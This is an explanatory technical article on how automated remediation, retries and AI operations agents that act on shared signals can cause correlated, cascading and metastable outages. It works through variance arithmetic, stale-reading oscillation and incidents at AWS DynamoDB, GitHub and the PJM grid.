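# Correlated failures when many automated agents respond to the same operational signals

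## How automated operations work and what a shared signal does

In most large computer systems, software detects faults and repairs many of them without waiting for a person. When many such programs receive the same signal and respond alike, their combined response can do more damage than the original fault. In the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, an ordinary precaution spread a fault. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that pass traffic to its email service. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy server, which hit the same defect, and that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours.

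An operational signal is any reading that automation acts on, such as an alert, a health check result, an error code or a load figure. Automated remediation is software that carries out a repair, such as a restart, without waiting for a person. A fleet is a large group of machines or agents that run the same or similar software.

### The control loop

Nearly all of this automation takes the form of a control loop, a process that runs continuously to keep some quantity near a chosen value. Kubernetes is a widely used system that runs software across many machines, and *Controllers*, part of its manual, explains the loop with a thermostat. The temperature someone sets is the desired state, and the room's actual temperature is the current state. The thermostat keeps measuring the room and switches the heating on or off to bring it closer to the setting.

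In a computer system the loop has five steps: measure, compare with a threshold, decide, act, and measure again. A load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over a group of servers, measures by sending each server a small test request, called a health check, and waiting for the reply. Amazon Web Services' *Health checks for your target groups* gives the usual defaults as one check every 30 seconds and a failure if no reply comes within 5 seconds. The default threshold is two failures in a row. Once a server crosses it, the rule allows only one decision, to take the server out of service, and the load balancer acts by sending that server's requests to the others. It keeps checking the removed server and puts it back after five successes in a row.

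With those defaults, a server that stops working just after passing a check keeps receiving users' requests for about 65 seconds, and one that stops just before a check keeps receiving them for about 35. A server that recovers waits at least two minutes before it gets its traffic back. These delays keep the load balancer from removing servers over a single lost message, but they also mean that it always acts on a slightly old reading.

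Of the five steps, measuring again is the one that causes trouble, because the action has changed what the loop measures. When the load balancer removes one server, each of the others carries more load and answers its next health check a little later. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but if the servers were already near their limit, it can push another one past the threshold. The load balancer then removes that server too, repeating the action that caused the problem.

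Autoscaling is a control loop that changes the number of servers, or of copies of a program, to match demand. The autoscaler in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* runs every 15 seconds by default. It multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of measured load to target load and rounds up:

new copies = current copies × (measured load ÷ target load)

In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies of a web application run at 90% processor use against a target of 75%. The ratio of use to target is 1.2, so the autoscaler raises the number of copies to 60. It makes no change when the ratio is within 10% of 1. By default, it can double the number of copies every 15 seconds, but it can only reduce them to the highest number it computed in the past five minutes. This delay prevents flapping, in which a loop keeps adding and removing copies as the reading fluctuates around the target.

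### Alerts, failover, retries and the control plane

An alert is a notice that a measurement has crossed a threshold. It may go to a person or directly to a program. For example, AWS's *REL11-BP03 Automate healing on all layers* describes an alert that starts a workflow to recreate a lost machine.

Failover moves traffic or work away from a component that the automation classifies as unhealthy. When a data centre loses power, for instance, its users' requests go to another one. This works only if the second data centre has enough spare capacity. AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources* advises engineers to check quotas, scaling levels and running machines before testing a failover.

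A retry is a repeated attempt at a request that failed. For example, a phone that gets no answer from a mail server tries again a second later. This is harmless from one phone but can cause problems when many do it at once. ThousandEyes (2024), a network-monitoring company, quoted Microsoft as saying that a change causing "an influx of retry requests" led to an outage of Outlook and other services in November 2024.

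Repairs that start, replace or reconfigure machines go through the control plane, the part of a system that creates, configures and repairs resources. The data plane is the part that serves users. Yan Cui, summarising an article by the Amazon engineer David Yanacek, says the control plane handles changes to the system and the data plane handles the day-to-day work of its resources. In an email service, for example, the control plane starts new mail servers and the data plane delivers messages. Thousands of machines may share one control plane, so otherwise unrelated repairs can compete for its capacity.

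### Four ways to lose ten servers

Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second, 100 each, and each can handle 130.

Automated remediation works best when failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. Suppose a disk fails in one of ten servers on Monday and a power supply fails in another on Thursday. After the first failure, the load balancer sends all requests to the other nine servers, which carry 111 requests a second each. Even if both machines are down together, the remaining eight carry 125 each, and users notice nothing. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the rest, three or more are down at once only about 0.01% of the time.

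Now suppose an engineer sends all ten servers the same faulty configuration file, and all ten crash. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault hits every server directly. Spare capacity does not help, because the spare servers have the fault too. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, notes that keeping emergency settings in one system that every server watches lets engineers change the settings faster but adds "risks of synchronized failure".

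A cascading failure spreads because each part that fails adds load or faults to the parts still working. Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second and three of them fail. The other seven get about 143 requests a second each, more than the 130 they can handle. When one of them runs out of memory and crashes, the remaining six get about 167 each, and the overload gets worse with every crash. Google defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. It estimates that an overload can spread from one group of servers across a whole service in a couple of minutes, because load balancers act so quickly.

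In a correlated response, many actors take the same or similar action at about the same time because they share a signal or a design, or can observe one another. This can happen even when no server is faulty. Suppose each of the ten servers runs a small repair program that restarts the server if the database takes longer than two seconds to reply. The rule is sensible because a restart often clears a stuck connection. But when the database, which all ten servers use, slows down for half a minute, all ten programs take the same reading and restart their healthy servers, and the slow service becomes unavailable. Each program does what its designer intended, but the rule doesn't account for the other nine servers.

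The slow database is a common cause of sorts, but this case differs from a common-cause failure because the outage depends on the repair automation. With the automation switched off, the faulty configuration file would still crash all ten servers, whereas the slow database would only leave ten slow servers that recover half a minute later. In a cascade, servers fail one after another, each because of the last, while ten repair programs can take out ten servers in the same second.

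Cloudsoft, a software company, described a real case similar to the invented example. An application's health check depended on a response from the database. Under extremely heavy load the database slowed down, the checks timed out, the load balancer removed the application servers, and the autoscaler began replacing them. The application was completely unavailable for a few minutes, so the load on the database dropped to zero, the checks passed again, and the cycle repeated. The alerts didn't page anyone, because they required 15 minutes of downtime and each cycle was shorter than that.

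AWS's load balancer guards against part of this by sending requests to all the servers if every one of them fails its health check. That seems right, since ten simultaneous failures are more likely to come from a bad check or a shared dependency than from ten broken machines. But this affects only routing, so an autoscaler that acts on the same failed checks can still terminate the servers.

Real outages combine these patterns. In the Microsoft case, every server had the same defect, which is a common cause, but the damage spread as a cascade.

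### Where the correlation comes from

Automated actors synchronize because they receive the same input, follow the same decision rule, or can see one another's actions.

A shared input can make automated agents fail together even when they have little else in common. In the Kubernetes manual's extended thermostat example, a different controller might also turn on a frost-protection heater if the room is very cold. Two devices with different purposes then heat the same room because of one reading, and if that reading is wrong, both respond wrongly. Cui's summary describes the same risk in health checks. Servers can fail individually or collectively, and a check that depends on something the whole fleet uses can remove every server from service when that dependency has a fault.

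Automated agents that share a decision rule can act at the same time even when their readings come from different places. Suppose two companies run the Kubernetes autoscaler with its default settings. Both autoscalers recompute every 15 seconds, ignore load up to 10% above the target, and can double the number of copies at each step. If a news event raises traffic to both companies' sites, both autoscalers add capacity within moments of each other, perhaps from the same cloud provider's stock of machines, though neither company chose to coordinate. Retries show the same effect on a smaller scale. Google warns that a brief network fault can cause programs to retry all at once if their waiting times have no random spread. It recommends randomising the wait, so that programs follow the same rule but retry at different times.

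When actors can see one another's actions, what one does becomes a signal for the next. Kubernetes controllers report the state of their work to a central server, where other control loops can read it and act on it. Actions can also become signals without a reporting channel. When one of the ten repair programs restarts its server, the load on each of the other nine rises by 11%. A neighbouring program with a rule about load may treat the rise as a fault and restart its server too. Kubernetes uses labels to mark which controller owns which piece of running software, so that one does not delete what another created, but the labels do not prevent effects that travel through shared load.

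Visibility can also prevent a correlated response. A repair program that detects three neighbours already restarting can wait its turn, if its rule includes that step. A fleet often has all three sources of correlation at once, because its members run the same software with the same settings and use the same monitoring system.

### What an AI operations agent adds

The automation described so far runs on fixed rules, in which a given reading leads to a given action. The repair script on each of the ten servers, for example, checks one reading and can take one action. An AI operations agent is a language-model agent that investigates alerts and can propose or carry out repairs. When it receives the same alert, it can read the logs, look up what changed in the past hour and query the database. It then interprets what it finds and chooses a response. If it has the permissions, it can restart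 the server, undo the change, move traffic elsewhere, add capacity, page a person or leave everything alone.

AWS describes a modest form of automated operations. An agent assesses what an event has affected, assigns each affected workload a severity, identifies the team that owns it and returns findings with recommendations. A fixed workflow then acts on the result. If the agent reports no findings, the workflow stops; otherwise it only opens a ticket and notifies the teams.

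*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) treats agents with wider powers as a form of control automation, since operations work means taking control actions to keep a system healthy. It draws on Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics which says that the more states a controller has to handle, the more complex it must be. A language model is complex enough that, in principle, it can handle faults nobody has written a script for, but this complexity also makes it harder for people to reason about what the automation will do. Hochstein expects that agents will fix many incidents but will one day meet one they cannot fix and make it worse by trying. He gives no example of this happening yet.

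In the example of the ten servers and the slow database, ten agents might each trace the delay to the database and leave their servers running, which the scripts could not do. But they might also each conclude that the database needs a failover, and order it ten times. An agent still has a decision rule, but much of it is inside a model, where an engineer cannot read it as code. Ten agents that run on the same model share that part of the rule.

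## The arithmetic of many agents acting at once

When agents in a large fleet share part of a decision rule, a slight tendency to act at the same time is enough to cause trouble, even if no single agent acts more often than before.

### The variance formula

Suppose N agents receive the same alert, and each starts a repair with probability p. If an agent that acts counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0, the average for one agent is p, and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is p(1−p). Averages add, so the expected number of agents acting is Np, no matter how strongly their actions are correlated.

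Variances add so simply only when the agents are independent. Otherwise the variance of the total also includes a covariance for every ordered pair of different agents, and there are N(N−1) such pairs. Covariance measures how far two agents' actions rise and fall together. If every pair has correlation r, each covariance is r × p(1−p), which gives

variance of the number acting = Np(1−p) + N(N−1) × r × p(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

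Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive this formula for AI agents drawing on a shared resource. Power engineers use the same formula for data centres whose electricity demand moves together. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) notes that the bracket equals 1 for independent sites and N for fully correlated ones. With ten sites and a correlation of 0.3, *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) puts the variance at 3.7 times what planners would expect if they assumed the sites were independent. With a thousand sites and the same correlation, the variance would be about 300 times what they would expect, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sites.

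If 1,000 agents each act on 5% of alerts, an average of 50 agents act on each alert. That is half the capacity of a control plane that can serve 100 repairs at once. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from that average.

| Correlation r | Average number acting | Standard deviation | Chance that more than 100 act | Chance that more than 300 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
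| 0 | 50 | 6.9 | under one in a billion | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 | 3% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 | 16% | 1.3% |
| 1 (all or none) | 50 | 218 | 5% | 5% |

The standard deviations follow from the formula alone, but the chances in the two middle rows also depend on how the correlation arises. The calculation assumes that the probability of acting varies from one alert to the next, following a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), and that the agents decide independently once that probability is set. A different assumption would change these percentages somewhat.

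A correlation of 0.01 is very hard to see in any two agents. If one acts, the chance that the other does too is 5.95% instead of 5%. But across the fleet, the same correlation more than triples the standard deviation, and overloads go from never happening to happening on about one alert in 33.

A larger fleet does not remove the variation caused by correlation. With 100,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is only 0.07% of the fleet, but at a correlation of 0.1 it stays close to 6.9% at any large fleet size. An operator who enlarges the control plane in proportion to the number of agents therefore keeps roughly the same risk of overload.

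### Why the bell curve misleads

A normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same average and standard deviation gives the wrong risks in this example, because the actual distribution is lopsided. On most alerts few agents act (fewer than ten on about a third of them), and on a few alerts very many do. At a correlation of 0.1, the normal distribution gives a 23% chance that fewer than zero agents act, which is impossible. Because it is symmetrical, it also gives a 23% chance that more than 100 act, which is too high. Its estimate of the chance that more than 300 act is about 80 times too low.

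Banks have the same problem with loans. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, splits each borrower's fortunes into a part that is the borrower's own and a part that depends on a common factor, such as the state of the economy. In a large portfolio the borrowers' own luck averages out, but the common factor does not, so it determines the shape of the losses. The usual argument for a bell curve fails because it assumes that all the luck is independent. For a fleet of agents, the shared alert is the common factor. In one example, each loan has a 1% chance of default and the correlation between the values of any two borrowers' assets is 0.4. To be 99.9% sure of covering its losses, the lender needs capital worth 11 standard deviations, where the bell curve would suggest 3.1.

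In the table's last row, all 1,000 agents act together on 5% of alerts and none act on the rest. The average is still 50 repairs per alert, although no alert produces exactly 50. Overloads are rarer than at a correlation of 0.1, but each one sends 1,000 repairs to a control plane built for 100. An operator could see a dozen alerts in a row with no repairs and conclude that the agents were idle.

Something close to this happened on the power grid in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. A 230-kilovolt line failed and the grid's protection correctly took it out of service, but data centres across the area switched to backup power at almost the same time. PJM, which operates the grid there, recorded a loss of about 3,800 megawatts of demand out of roughly 100,000. The sudden drop raised the voltage, which set off a second wave of disconnections, but the grid coped. A PJM official blamed data centres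 for being "too sensitive". Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs their power systems, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. In his account, the data centres disconnected together because the industry had copied its designs from campus to campus.

Savalia's best evidence is a smaller event in July 2024, when one line produced six brief faults in 82 seconds. Most of the lasting loss of load, about 1.26 of 1.5 gigawatts, came at the third voltage dip. Many data centres count these dips and typically disconnect after three within a minute, so their counters reached three at the same time.

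### Acting on an old reading

The variance formula describes a single moment. When agents act repeatedly, the age of their readings also matters, because agents using old readings keep correcting a fault after they have corrected it enough.

Suppose a service runs on 500 servers, and at minute 0 demand jumps to a level that needs 600. A hundred agents manage the service. Every minute, each agent reads the same load figure, which is two minutes old. It adds one server if the figure shows a shortage, removes one if it shows a surplus, and otherwise does nothing. The changes take effect by the next minute.

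| Minute | Servers running | Actual state | State the agents read | Combined action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 500 | 100 short | balanced | none |
| 2 | 500 | 100 short | 100 short | add 100 |
| 3 | 600 | balanced | 100 short | add 100 |
| 4 | 700 | 100 spare | 100 short | add 100 |
| 5 | 800 | 200 spare | balanced | none |
| 6 | 800 | 200 spare | 100 spare | remove 100 |
| 7 | 700 | 100 spare | 200 spare | remove 100 |
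| 8 | 600 | balanced | 200 spare | remove 100 |
| 9 | 500 | 100 short | 100 spare | remove 100 |
| 10 | 400 | 200 short | balanced | none |
| 11 | 400 | 200 short | 100 short | add 100 |

By minute 3 the service has exactly as many servers as it needs, but the agents keep adding more for another two minutes. They then remove too many, and by minute 10 the shortage is twice as large as the original one. Without intervention, the number of servers swings between 400 and 800 indefinitely.

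With a current reading, the agents would have added 100 servers in minute 0 and stopped. A single agent with the same two-minute delay would have overshot by only two servers, because the overshoot is the delay multiplied by the number of servers added per minute. But it would have needed more than an hour and a half to make up the shortage, which is why operators want many agents. Even with a current reading, the hundred agents would have added 100 servers if the service had needed only 30 more, because each responds to the shortage without allowing for the other 99.

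Routing work to the least busy server goes wrong in the same way. Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, simulated 100 servers running at 90% of capacity, with load figures updated at intervals. Sending each task to the server with the shortest listed queue works best when the list is current, but even a small delay made it worse than picking a server at random, because every task that arrived between updates went to the same few servers. Brooker (2012), in *The power of two random choices*, simulated ten servers and found that they alternated between busy and quiet in the same way. In both studies, picking two servers at random and using the less loaded one did well over a wide range of delays, because it uses the load figures without sending every task to the same place.

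There can be a sharp limit to how much delay a system tolerates. In the model in *Managing Information in Queues* (2016), customers choose between two queues using lengths that are out of date by a fixed time. The queues settle down if the delay is below a critical value and oscillate forever if it is above. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) finds that also telling customers how fast each queue is growing can raise this limit, if queue length and growth rate are given the right weights. Better networks have not eliminated the problem, and *Balanced allocation* (2026) still lists stale information among the conditions that a load balancer for globally distributed servers must handle.

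### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur devised a puzzle that shows why cleverer agents would still find it hard to allow for one another. In his *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), 100 people decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 of them turn up. They cannot consult one another, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

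Suppose they all reason identically from that record. If they predict a quiet night, all 100 go and the bar is packed, and if they predict a crowd, nobody goes. Any forecast they share, however sophisticated, turns out wrong because they all act on it. For example, if they all assume each week's attendance will match the previous week's, an attendance of 35 is followed by 100, then 0, then 100 again, much like the servers in the table.

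If each person instead goes with a probability of 60%, using a private random number, attendance averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 5. It still reaches 60 on slightly more than half of nights, but it passes 70 on fewer than 2%, so the crowding is mild. Lowering the probability to 50% cuts the share of nights that reach 60 to about 3%, but leaves ten more places empty on an average night.

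Everyone follows the same rule here too. Mori and Johnson point out that a shared rule is safe if the agents randomise independently, and that the danger comes from similar deterministic reasoning about a shared history. But each person must draw a separate random number. If all 100 people used the same one, either all of them or none of them would act, as before.

Agents that pursue their own success may also choose a probability that causes more overloads. Mori and Johnson work through a case with three agents and room for one, where an agent wins by going when there is room or by staying away when there is not. If each agent goes with probability one third, demand matches capacity on average and overloads occur in 26% of rounds. A probability of one half produces the most winners but raises overloads to 50% of rounds.

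Agents that follow different rules can avoid all making the same choice, even if none of them chooses at random. Arthur gave each of 100 simulated people a random handful of forecasting rules, drawn from several dozen types, and had them act on whichever rule had lately been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, with about 40% of the forecasts in use predicting a crowd and 60% predicting none. *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2004) showed that even simple automatons can organise themselves around the bar's capacity. But the rules have to differ. Arthur notes that if every rule predicted a quiet night, all 100 people would always show up. Language models in Mori and Johnson's trials mostly did worse than random choice.

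### When acting together is harmless or useful

Correlation does no harm when there is enough capacity for all the actions. If the control plane could serve 1,000 repairs at once, all 1,000 agents could act together without overloading it, although most of that capacity would usually sit idle. Correlation also matters little when the actions share no resources, as when each agent deletes temporary files from its own machine.

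The correlation between agents' actions can also be negative. If the agents take turns, so that one acting makes the others less likely to act, the variance in the number acting is lower than it would be for independent agents. If a rota lets exactly 50 agents act each time, the variance is zero.

Sometimes agents are meant to act together. When a faulty update is spreading through a fleet, the operator wants every installer to stop at once, because each one that continues breaks more machines. But a joint stop is safe only if nothing depends on the activity that stops. When the Virginia data centres stopped drawing power together, the grid had to absorb the excess.

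German solar plants had a similar problem. The frequency of the European grid rises above 50 hertz when generation exceeds demand, and reducing solar output then helps. But many plants were set to switch off at exactly 50.2 hertz. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), a simultaneous shutdown could have removed more than the 3 gigawatts that Europe's reserve could replace, and the government ordered a retrofit. Clean Energy Wire reports that solar plants now reduce their output in stages at different frequencies, which has helped to steady the grid in some cases. The plants still respond to the same signal in the same direction, but a small rise in frequency now reduces their combined output only slightly.

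## Retries and recovery work that keep an overload going

When many programs react to a fault at once, they create extra work that can overload the system. In some outages the overload lasts for hours after the fault has ended, because it makes requests fail and the failed requests create more work. An overload that the system's own reactions sustain in this way is called a metastable failure. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term to cover outages that engineers had called retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion. Brooker (2021) thinks the paper overstates its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew the problem well.

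### A database that cannot recover

In a version of the paper's retry example, a database can answer 300 queries a second. A web application sends it 280, waits one second for each answer, and retries once if none comes. Normally the answers arrive in time and the application rarely retries. Then a network fault cuts the connection for ten seconds. When the connection returns, at least 2,800 delayed queries reach the database together and take more than nine seconds to clear. New queries wait behind them for longer than a second, so the application sends each one twice.

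The network has worked normally since the tenth second, but the database now receives 560 queries a second and can answer 300, so its queue grows by 260 every second. By the time it answers a query, the application has stopped waiting. The database is running at full capacity, but its goodput, the rate of work completed successfully, is close to zero.

Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states. Below 150 queries a second, this system is stable, because the database can keep up and clear its backlog even if the application sends every query twice. Between 150 and 300, it is vulnerable, and works normally until a large enough trigger occurs. Once retries are feeding the overload, the system is in the metastable failure state, and a small cut in traffic won't get it out. At 200 queries a second, which the database handled easily before the fault, retries still double the load to 400, above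 the database's limit of 300.

The feedback that keeps the failure going is called the sustaining loop. Bronson and colleagues call this loop, rather than the network fault, the root cause because many different triggers can start it. If engineers repair only the network, a slow disk or a rush of users can later bring down the same database.

Operators usually choose to run their systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) deals with 90% of requests, the system can handle 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. To stay stable, the operator would have to give up most of the capacity the cache adds.

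Huang and colleagues also give a general formula for the safe load:

stable load = normal capacity ÷ (largest increase in load × largest loss of capacity)

The effects of added load and lost capacity multiply. If retries can at most triple the load and the overload can at most halve the capacity, the system is certain to recover only when it normally runs below a sixth of its capacity. If retries are unlimited, recovery isn't guaranteed at any load. One database cluster in the study ran at 10% to 30% of capacity and recovered from a severe trigger without intervention, but running at that level left most of its machines' capacity idle.

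### How retries multiply across layers

A single retry can at most double the load, but large services have several layers, and each may retry on its own. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, which calls an order service, which calls a database, and each caller makes up to four attempts. If the database is down, the order service tries it four times for every call it receives. The web server calls the order service four times for each request from the app, and the app sends its request four times, so one tap on the phone can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts to reach the database.

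Attempts to reach the database stop at the first success or after 64 failures. If each attempt fails with probability f, independently of the others, the average number of attempts is (1 − f⁶⁴) ÷ (1 − f).

| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts, one layer retrying | Average attempts, three layers retrying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47 |
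| 100% | 4 | 64 |

When half the attempts fail, three layers of retries add little more load than one, so a test with a mild fault would not reveal the danger. In a real overload, the failures are also not independent, because extra attempts raise the failure rate, which causes more retries.

Retries can also hide a fault while it grows. GitHub (2025) describes an incident in which retries at first masked poor connections between its load balancers and search machines. The queued retries then overwhelmed the load balancers.

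### The evidence from past outages

Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports, more than 600 of them according to Huang (2022), to find out how common metastable failures are. They looked for a temporary trigger, something that amplified the work, and typical recovery measures such as load shedding, in which operators refuse part of the traffic. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations.

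The 21 cases are a small share of the 600, but many reports contained too little detail to judge, and the researchers marked several of the 21 as only plausible. The share is higher among the worst outages. Huang and colleagues attribute at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade to metastable failures.

Retries were the most common effect that kept an overload going, appearing in more than half the cases studied. In one outage at Spotify, the software also wrote extra log entries for every request that timed out, so failed requests took more work than successful ones. In a case involving the Cassandra database, restarted servers had to catch up on the work they had missed while the other servers were already carrying their load. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and about 35% of incidents involved a spike in load. Operators shed load in over 55%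 of cases, but that figure is partly circular because the researchers used load shedding as a clue when they picked the cases.

The same team then caused such failures deliberately. In one experiment, a program sent a steady stream of requests to three copies of a MongoDB database, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries. The researchers briefly took away most of the main copy's processor time.

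| Processor time removed | Duration | Successful requests per second beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while goodput fell by about 90%, to 600. The researchers restored the processor time, but the database still had not recovered when the run ended several minutes later. Only one second, or two percentage points of processor time, separated a brief dip from a lasting outage. An operator who has seen a system survive a fault therefore knows little about whether it would survive a slightly larger one.

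A second experiment put a cache in front of a database and deleted the most popular items. At low traffic the system recovered even from an empty cache. At higher traffic the database became so slow that requests timed out before the application could put their answers back in the cache, so the cache stayed empty. Raising the timeout from one second to two made the system harder to push into this state, but the application also took longer to detect failed requests.

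### Predicting the tipping point

Testing every combination of timeout, queue size and load on a real service would take far too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at AWS that starts with a quick mathematical model, checks the model's predictions in a simulation and then in an imitation of the service, and only then stress-tests the real one.

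In one simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. The client waits five seconds and retries up to five times. Traffic rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. If the server's queue can hold 150 requests, the server is still overloaded half an hour later, but if the queue can hold only 35, it recovers.

The waiting times explain the difference. A request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, by which time the client has long since given up. At the back of a queue of 35, it waits 3.5 seconds, and the answer is still useful. With the short queue, the server rejects more requests during the surge but doesn't waste capacity on abandoned ones.

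Isaacs and colleagues report that AWS already uses the method on some control-plane services, but they stress that the models have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them. In their example, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests in the imitation service than in the simulation. A follow-up, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), examines mathematically which queue sizes, request rates and retry policies make retry storms possible.

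### Loops made of sensible parts

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that earlier work on metastable failures describes their symptoms and not their cause. They define a metastable fault as a cycle of components in which each, by trying to stabilise itself, can disturb the next. The fault is part of the design and may do no harm for years. It becomes a failure when the order and timing of actions favour disturbance over recovery.

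In one model of a retry storm, a server can process 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. It handles retries and new requests from a single queue in order of arrival. After a long surge, it spends much of its time on retries of requests it has already answered, so new requests time out too. If the server keeps retries in a separate queue and serves new requests first, the storm dies down without reducing users' traffic. Progressively increasing the time between retries also works, but it makes users wait.

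Their main case involves automated remediation. A large gaming company used a program called a cluster manager to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending regular signals, called heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke a spare. After several servers crashed, the others had to carry their load and became too busy to send heartbeats on time, so the manager put these healthy servers to sleep too. Sleep took effect at once but waking a spare was slow, so even fewer servers carried the load and more heartbeats went missing. When the spares woke, they were overloaded as well. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

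Neither program was obviously wrong, and a definition based on steady overload would have missed this case. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager to delay each sleep command until the replacement has had time to start. In their model, the delay must be longer than the waking time plus the heartbeat timeout. They proved that this version always recovers once the crashes stop, under simplifying assumptions such as overload ending as soon as enough servers are active. The proof covers only a model of the cluster, and they don't report a trial in production.

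### DynamoDB, September 2015

DynamoDB, an AWS database service, divides customers' tables into pieces and spreads them over many storage servers. Each server regularly requests its membership, the list of pieces it is responsible for, from a central metadata service. If the list does not arrive within a time limit, the server stops accepting customers' requests and requests the list again. This is a reasonable precaution, because the server can't confirm which data it should hold.

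According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, a popular new indexing feature had made many of these lists much longer in the preceding months. The metadata service needed almost the whole time limit to prepare some of them. AWS was not monitoring the size of the lists closely enough to notice.

At 2:19 a.m. Pacific time on 20 September 2015, a brief network fault affected some of the storage servers. They all requested their lists from the metadata service at once, slowing it until its responses exceeded the time limit. The servers withdrew from service and retried. Their retries kept the metadata service so busy that routine requests from servers unaffected by the fault also timed out, and those servers withdrew too. Some servers obtained their lists and returned to service but failed the next check. By 2:37 the error rate was far above anything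 in the previous three years, and it settled at about 55%.

Engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was too overloaded to process their administrative requests. At 5:06, after several failed attempts, they decided to pause requests to the service. The retries subsided, and the engineers added the capacity and let the storage servers send requests again. By 7:10 most customers could work normally again.

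The pause also disrupted other AWS services. The message-queue service, which depends on DynamoDB, had seen only slightly more errors than usual until DynamoDB stopped all traffic at 5:45. The queue service's error rate then rose sharply and stayed high until 7:10. The autoscaling service had postponed so many launches and shutdowns that it took until 10:52 to work through them.

AWS afterwards added capacity to the metadata service, reduced how often storage servers requested their lists, and allowed more time for each request. It also planned to divide the service into many separate copies so that one overload could not affect every storage server.

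### GitHub, August 2026

On 17 August 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. According to GitHub (2026), it began when traffic at a data centre in the central United States reached a new peak. A sidecar, a helper program that runs beside a service and handles its network traffic, reached its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaler should have added capacity, but the overload did not trigger it because its policy monitored the service and not the sidecar.

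The trouble spread until four load balancers could accept no more network traffic. Requests to confirm users' identities take the same route, and many failed or took too long. GitHub's gateways, which pass outside requests to internal services, retried these requests and overloaded the load balancers further. At the worst point, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of some kinds of download.

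Engineers moved part of the traffic to Northern Virginia and shut down the load-balancing software on all four machines at once, which brought broad recovery immediately. Most services were working again by 16:36 UTC, but not Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Slow replies from one internal service had set off a hidden bug in the code editor VS Code. After one failed request for a Copilot access token (a temporary pass), the editor could send many more. Requests to the token service rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Copilot did not fully recover until 21:02, almost four and a half hours after most other services.

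The Copilot part of this incident fits the definition of a metastable failure well, though GitHub does not use the term, because retries kept the token service overloaded after the original fault had gone. The earlier part is less clear, because GitHub does not report how long the peak in ordinary traffic lasted. In Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, Hochstein points out that the gateway's retries and the editor's retries were independent. He adds that GitHub could not send users a corrected editor during an incident, so its engineers had to stop the loop from the server side.

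In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), chief technology officer Vlad Fedorov calls the outage a capacity failure. He reports that monthly commits, or saved sets of code changes, had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April, but he does not attribute the August peak to AI agents.

In April, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, he had blamed months of poor reliability on unexpectedly heavy load from agents. GitHub had begun preparing in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February had raised the target to thirtyfold. Gergely is sceptical of the explanation because the load had grown only about 3.5-fold in two years and GitHub's competitors, presumably under similar pressure, had fewer outages. Agents probably contributed to GitHub's growth, but GitHub has published nothing that ties the peak on 17 August to them, and the retry loop came from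 an ordinary bug in an editor.

### Breaking the loop

Engineers usually fix the trigger first, but once the loop is running they also have to cut the load below the stable level and keep it there until the backlog clears. In the example of the database that can handle 300 queries a second, one minute of the loop adds 15,600 queries to the queue. If the operator cuts traffic from 280 to 140 queries a second, the loop doubles that to 280, so the queue shrinks by only 20 a second and takes 13 minutes to clear. With a cut to 50 a second, it clears in 78 seconds, so a deep cut can turn away fewer users in total than a cautious one.

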